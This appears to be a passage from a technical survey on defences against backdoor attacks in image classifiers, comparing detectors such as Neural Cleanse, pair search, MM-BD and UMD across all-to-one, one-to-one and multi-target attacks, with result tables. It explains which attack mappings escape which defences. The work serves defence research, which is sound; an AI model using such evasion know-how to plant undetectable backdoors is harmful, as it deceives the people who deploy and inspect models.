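The success rates so far come from models that nobody inspected, but a defender may test a model for backdoors, or try to repair it, before using it. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger has the same effect on images of every class, which makes the backdoor easy to learn but also gives the defender something specific to look for. Several well-known defences work well against all-to-one attacks and poorly against other mappings.

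### Searching for one change that works on every class

Neural Cleanse, a detection method from 2019, needs only the trained classifier and a small set of clean images. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that the trigger covers a small area and that every class except the target is a source class. For each possible target t, it searches for a pattern and a mask that together send images of all the other classes to t. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The search minimises

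λ × (sum of the mask's values) − average over images from all classes except t of (probability of t for the altered image)

where λ sets how heavily a large mask counts against a solution.

In a clean classifier, it usually takes a large change to the images to get birds, cats and ships all classified as trucks. In a classifier with an all-to-one backdoor targeting "truck", the small trigger is enough. If most labels require a patch of about 100 pixels and "truck" requires only 9, "truck" is probably the backdoor's target. Neural Cleanse flags a label when its patch is much smaller than the median, relative to how much patch sizes usually vary.

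The toy model shows why a one-to-one backdoor can escape this search. Suppose a trigger's effect on the logits is proportional to its strength, and a clean image has a logit of 4 for its true class. At full strength, an all-to-one trigger raises "truck" by 6, while a selective trigger raises "truck" by 3 and lowers "cat" by 3. The all-to-one trigger flips every class to "truck" above two thirds of its full strength. The selective trigger flips cats at the same threshold, but it must exceed four thirds of its full strength to flip birds and ships. A search over all classes therefore has to find a change twice as strong, which may not stand out from the changes that other labels need. A search over cats alone would find equally weak changes in both models.

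### Finding attacks with one source class

Xiang and colleagues propose searching each pair of source and target classes separately. They compared this pair search with Neural Cleanse on the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, in groups of 25. The ranges in the table cover four versions of Neural Cleanse and five of the pair search.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | Pair search |
|---|---|---|
| One source class, four-pixel trigger: detected | 36% to 56% | 92% to 100% |
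| One source class, chessboard trigger: detected | 16% to 64% | 92% |
| Nine source classes, chessboard trigger: detected | 88% to 100% | 100% |
| No backdoor: wrongly flagged | 4% to 28% | 0% |

The pair search did better even though it had to name a correct source class as well as the target.

Xiang and colleagues also expect attackers to avoid using many source classes, because this would put more triggered images into the training set and make the attack easier to notice. But using more source classes adds triggered images only if each class supplies a fixed number. In their experiments, the all-to-one attack used slightly fewer poisoned images than the one-to-one attack.

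Testing every pair of classes should in theory take as long as Neural Cleanse. Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, but each search uses images of one class instead of nine. In practice the pair search was faster with the four-pixel trigger, taking 698 seconds per network compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse, because a change that works on one class is easier to find. The number of pairs still grows quickly with the number of classes, to 1,806 for the 43 traffic signs and 10,100 for the actions in UCF-101. In a later comparison of detectors, *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) ran the full pair search only on CIFAR-10, because datasets with more classes would have taken too long.

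Their results also show that Neural Cleanse can detect attacks with one source class. On CIFAR-10, it detected 93% of one-source attacks and 97% of all-to-one attacks with one kind of patch trigger, and 90% and 77% with another. With a chessboard trigger, it detected 67% of one-source attacks and 100% of all-to-one attacks. Leakage probably explains why it detected more one-source attacks with the patches, since a patch that also works on many other classes resembles an all-to-one trigger. However, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 43% of the clean networks in this comparison.

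Wang, Xiang and colleagues propose MM-BD, a detector that works without reconstructing the trigger. For each class, it searches for the input that gives that class the largest logit lead over all others. It then checks whether one class has an abnormally large maximum lead. The search starts from random pixels, so the defender needs no clean images.

A linear classifier shows why a backdoor might increase this lead. Suppose that for every training image, the logit for the image's label is at least τ above every other logit. A clean cat image then has a "cat" logit at least τ above its "truck" logit. Once the attacker adds the trigger and relabels the image "truck", the "truck" logit must be at least τ above the "cat" logit. The trigger alone must therefore shift the difference by at least 2τ, twice the minimum lead for a clean training image. This argument covers the target's lead over every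 other class in an all-to-one attack, but only its lead over the source class when there is just one source.

MM-BD detected 77% to 90% of one-source attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on the trigger, and 90% to 100% of all-to-one attacks. It wrongly flagged 13% of clean networks. All-to-one attacks were still easier to detect, but the difference was much smaller than in Xiang and colleagues' tests of Neural Cleanse.

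### Six defences against attacks with several targets

The differences are larger when an attack has several targets. Wang and colleagues tested six defences on CIFAR-10 networks trained with the white-square trigger and 5% of the data poisoned:

- Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for samples that the network learns unusually early and then trains the network to forget them.
- The Victim and the Beneficiary uses a poisoned model to help train a clean one.
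- SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC look for inputs whose predicted label stays the same when the defender scales up the pixel values or the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues added a step that removes the backdoor using the inputs these methods flag.
- Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger, which the defender can then train the network to ignore.
- Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images.

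The table shows how often the attack still succeeded after each defence, averaged over five runs.

| Defence | One target (all-to-one) | Two targets | Ten targets (all-to-all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 2.0% | 86.0% | 79.0% |
| The Victim and the Beneficiary | 0.7% | 4.6% | 85.4% |
| IBD-PSC | 0.6% | 5.9% | 72.5% |
| SCALE-UP | 12.1% | 46.6% | 73.3% |
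| Neural Cleanse | 6.0% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 1.3% | 79.3% | 5.8% |

Without a defence, the all-to-one attack had a higher success rate than the ten-target attack, but after any of the first five defences, the ten-target attack's rate was 61 to 85 percentage points higher. Fine-pruning was the exception, but its results varied widely between runs. With eight targets, the attack's success rate after fine-pruning averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 40 points.

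The defences that failed rely, in different ways, on the trigger having the same simple effect on every image. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, relies on the model learning the backdoor quickly, which Wang and colleagues saw only when the attack had a single target.

A further experiment supports this explanation. In the extended version of their paper, Wang and colleagues tested an attack with a separate trigger for each target. IBD-PSC reduced its success rate to below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets. Each trigger sends every class to one label, so the attack is a set of all-to-one backdoors. Having many targets was therefore not enough to defeat the defence when each trigger affected every class in the same way.

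The results also depend on the poisoning rate. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the ten-target attack succeeded only 43.8% of the time before any defence, and Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced this to 2.3%. The same defence left a success rate of 44.1% at 0.6% poisoning and 79.0% at 5%. Neural Cleanse had little effect even at the lowest rate, leaving 40.9%. An attack with many targets resists these defences most strongly when it has plenty of poisoned samples, which it also needs to work reliably. Wang and colleagues did not report how all-to-one attacks fared against the defences at the lower rates.

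### Detecting arbitrary mappings

The pair search by Xiang and colleagues makes no assumption about the number of source classes, but it assumes a single target. Xiang, Xiong and Li designed UMD to work without either assumption. It first reconstructs a small trigger for every pair of source and target classes. Some pairs have a small trigger even in a clean classifier, because the classes are easy to confuse. When Xiang, Xiong and Li looked only for unusually small triggers, they wrongly flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 networks.

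UMD therefore also measures how well the trigger found for one pair works on another:

transferability from pair A to pair B = share of images from B's source class that A's trigger sends to B's target class

An attack that turns cats into trucks and ships into birds uses the same trigger for both pairs of classes, so the pattern reconstructed from cats should also turn ships into birds. Pairs that are naturally easy to confuse don't share a trigger in this way. UMD looks for a group of pairs whose reconstructed triggers work on one another but not on pairs outside the group, and flags the model if those triggers are also abnormally small.

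The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 networks that each detector classified correctly, out of 10 clean networks and 20 for each type of attack. Half the attacks used a small patch and half a large, faint X. K-Arm is another detector that assumes a single target. Xiang, Xiong and Li set its alarm threshold using networks they already knew to be clean or backdoored, an advantage the other three detectors did not have.

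| Detector | Clean | All-to-one | Two class pairs | Five class pairs | Eight class pairs | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 60% | 55% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Pair search | 70% | 55% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 45% |
| K-Arm | fixed in advance | 100% | 90% | 70% | 65% | 45% |
| UMD | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 95% |

UMD detected every mapping about equally well. It also detected 80% to 100% of the attacks on traffic signs and 75% to 100% of those on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. It took about 20 minutes per network on CIFAR-10 and two and a half hours on traffic signs.

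UMD always selects at least two class pairs, so a one-to-one attack should be hard for it to detect. It still detected eight out of ten, because leakage had created more pairs with the same target. UMD may do worse on one-to-one attacks that leak less.

Knowing the pairs also helps the defender repair the model. Xiang, Xiong and Li added the reconstructed triggers to clean images from the source classes, kept the correct labels and trained the network a little further. These images work like cover samples, except that the defender supplies them and they come from the classes under attack. The average attack success rate fell to 11.2% or less for every mapping they tried, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 1.8 points.

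### When every class is a target

MM-BD compares a model's classes with one another, which works only if most of them are normal. An all-to-all attack leaves no normal class for comparison, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that MM-BD in its usual form cannot detect such attacks. When they instead compared the leads with those in ten clean networks, they could separate attacked networks from clean ones almost perfectly, but a defender often has no clean networks for the same task.

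Repairing the model was easier than detecting the attack. The repair method limits how active each neuron can become, using the lowest limits that preserve accuracy on clean images. It doesn't depend on the number of target classes, and it cut the average success rate of ten all-to-all attacks to 1.7%, with a clean accuracy of 89.3%. However, each class pair in these attacks had its own trigger, so the result doesn't show how well the method removes an all-to-all backdoor with one shared trigger. The method also failed against the chessboard attacks on CIFAR-10, which still had success rates above 99% after repair with 20 clean images per class, because that trigger hardly raises the neurons' activity.

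More recent defences address all-to-all attacks in similar ways. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes a detector that examines only the most suspicious class, which suits an all-to-one attack. To detect attacks with more targets, the defender has to adjust the alarm threshold using additional knowledge of the task. The accompanying repair method needs no such adjustment, and it reduced the success rate of an all-to-all attack on gesture recordings from 63.9% to 16.0%. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) identifies backdoored models by examining the parameters of a network's last layer, where an all-to-all attack leaves anomalies for every class. A defender who has downloaded several models can also compare them and look for outliers.

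Other repair methods rely on a property that doesn't obviously depend on the mapping. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) argue that a backdoored network has to fit both clean and poisoned data, and therefore settles where small changes to its parameters raise the loss sharply. Their method retrains the network on a small clean dataset to reach a region where the loss is flatter. They tested it on images and video, including UCF-101. The argument could apply to any mapping, but their definition of an attack gives every triggered input the same target label, as in an all-to-one attack.

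### Defences tested on only one mapping

All-to-one attacks use the mapping that is easiest to learn, and a defence that works against them may not stop a one-to-one or multi-target attack, as the results for Neural Cleanse and Anti-Backdoor Learning show. A fair evaluation would include at least one attack with a single source class and one with several targets.

Such tests are limited because these attacks are hard to plant. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested one-source attacks only on CIFAR-10, because a single class in CIFAR-100 or the traffic-sign data had too few images for a successful attack. Li and colleagues gave a similar reason for studying only all-to-one attacks on video. A small number of images doesn't always prevent an attack on traffic signs, however, since Tang and colleagues planted a reliable backdoor with 200 images of one sign. Xiang, Xiong and Li also left out patch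 attacks with eight class pairs and all-to-all patch attacks on Imagenette, because most of them had failed.

When a defence is tested against a harder mapping, the attack's success rate before the defence matters as much as the rate afterwards. In the experiments on spiking networks, doubling the amount of poisoned data unexpectedly lowered the all-to-all attack's success from 63.9% to 11.8% with no defence in place. If only the rate afterwards were reported, a defence that did nothing would have seemed effective against the second attack.
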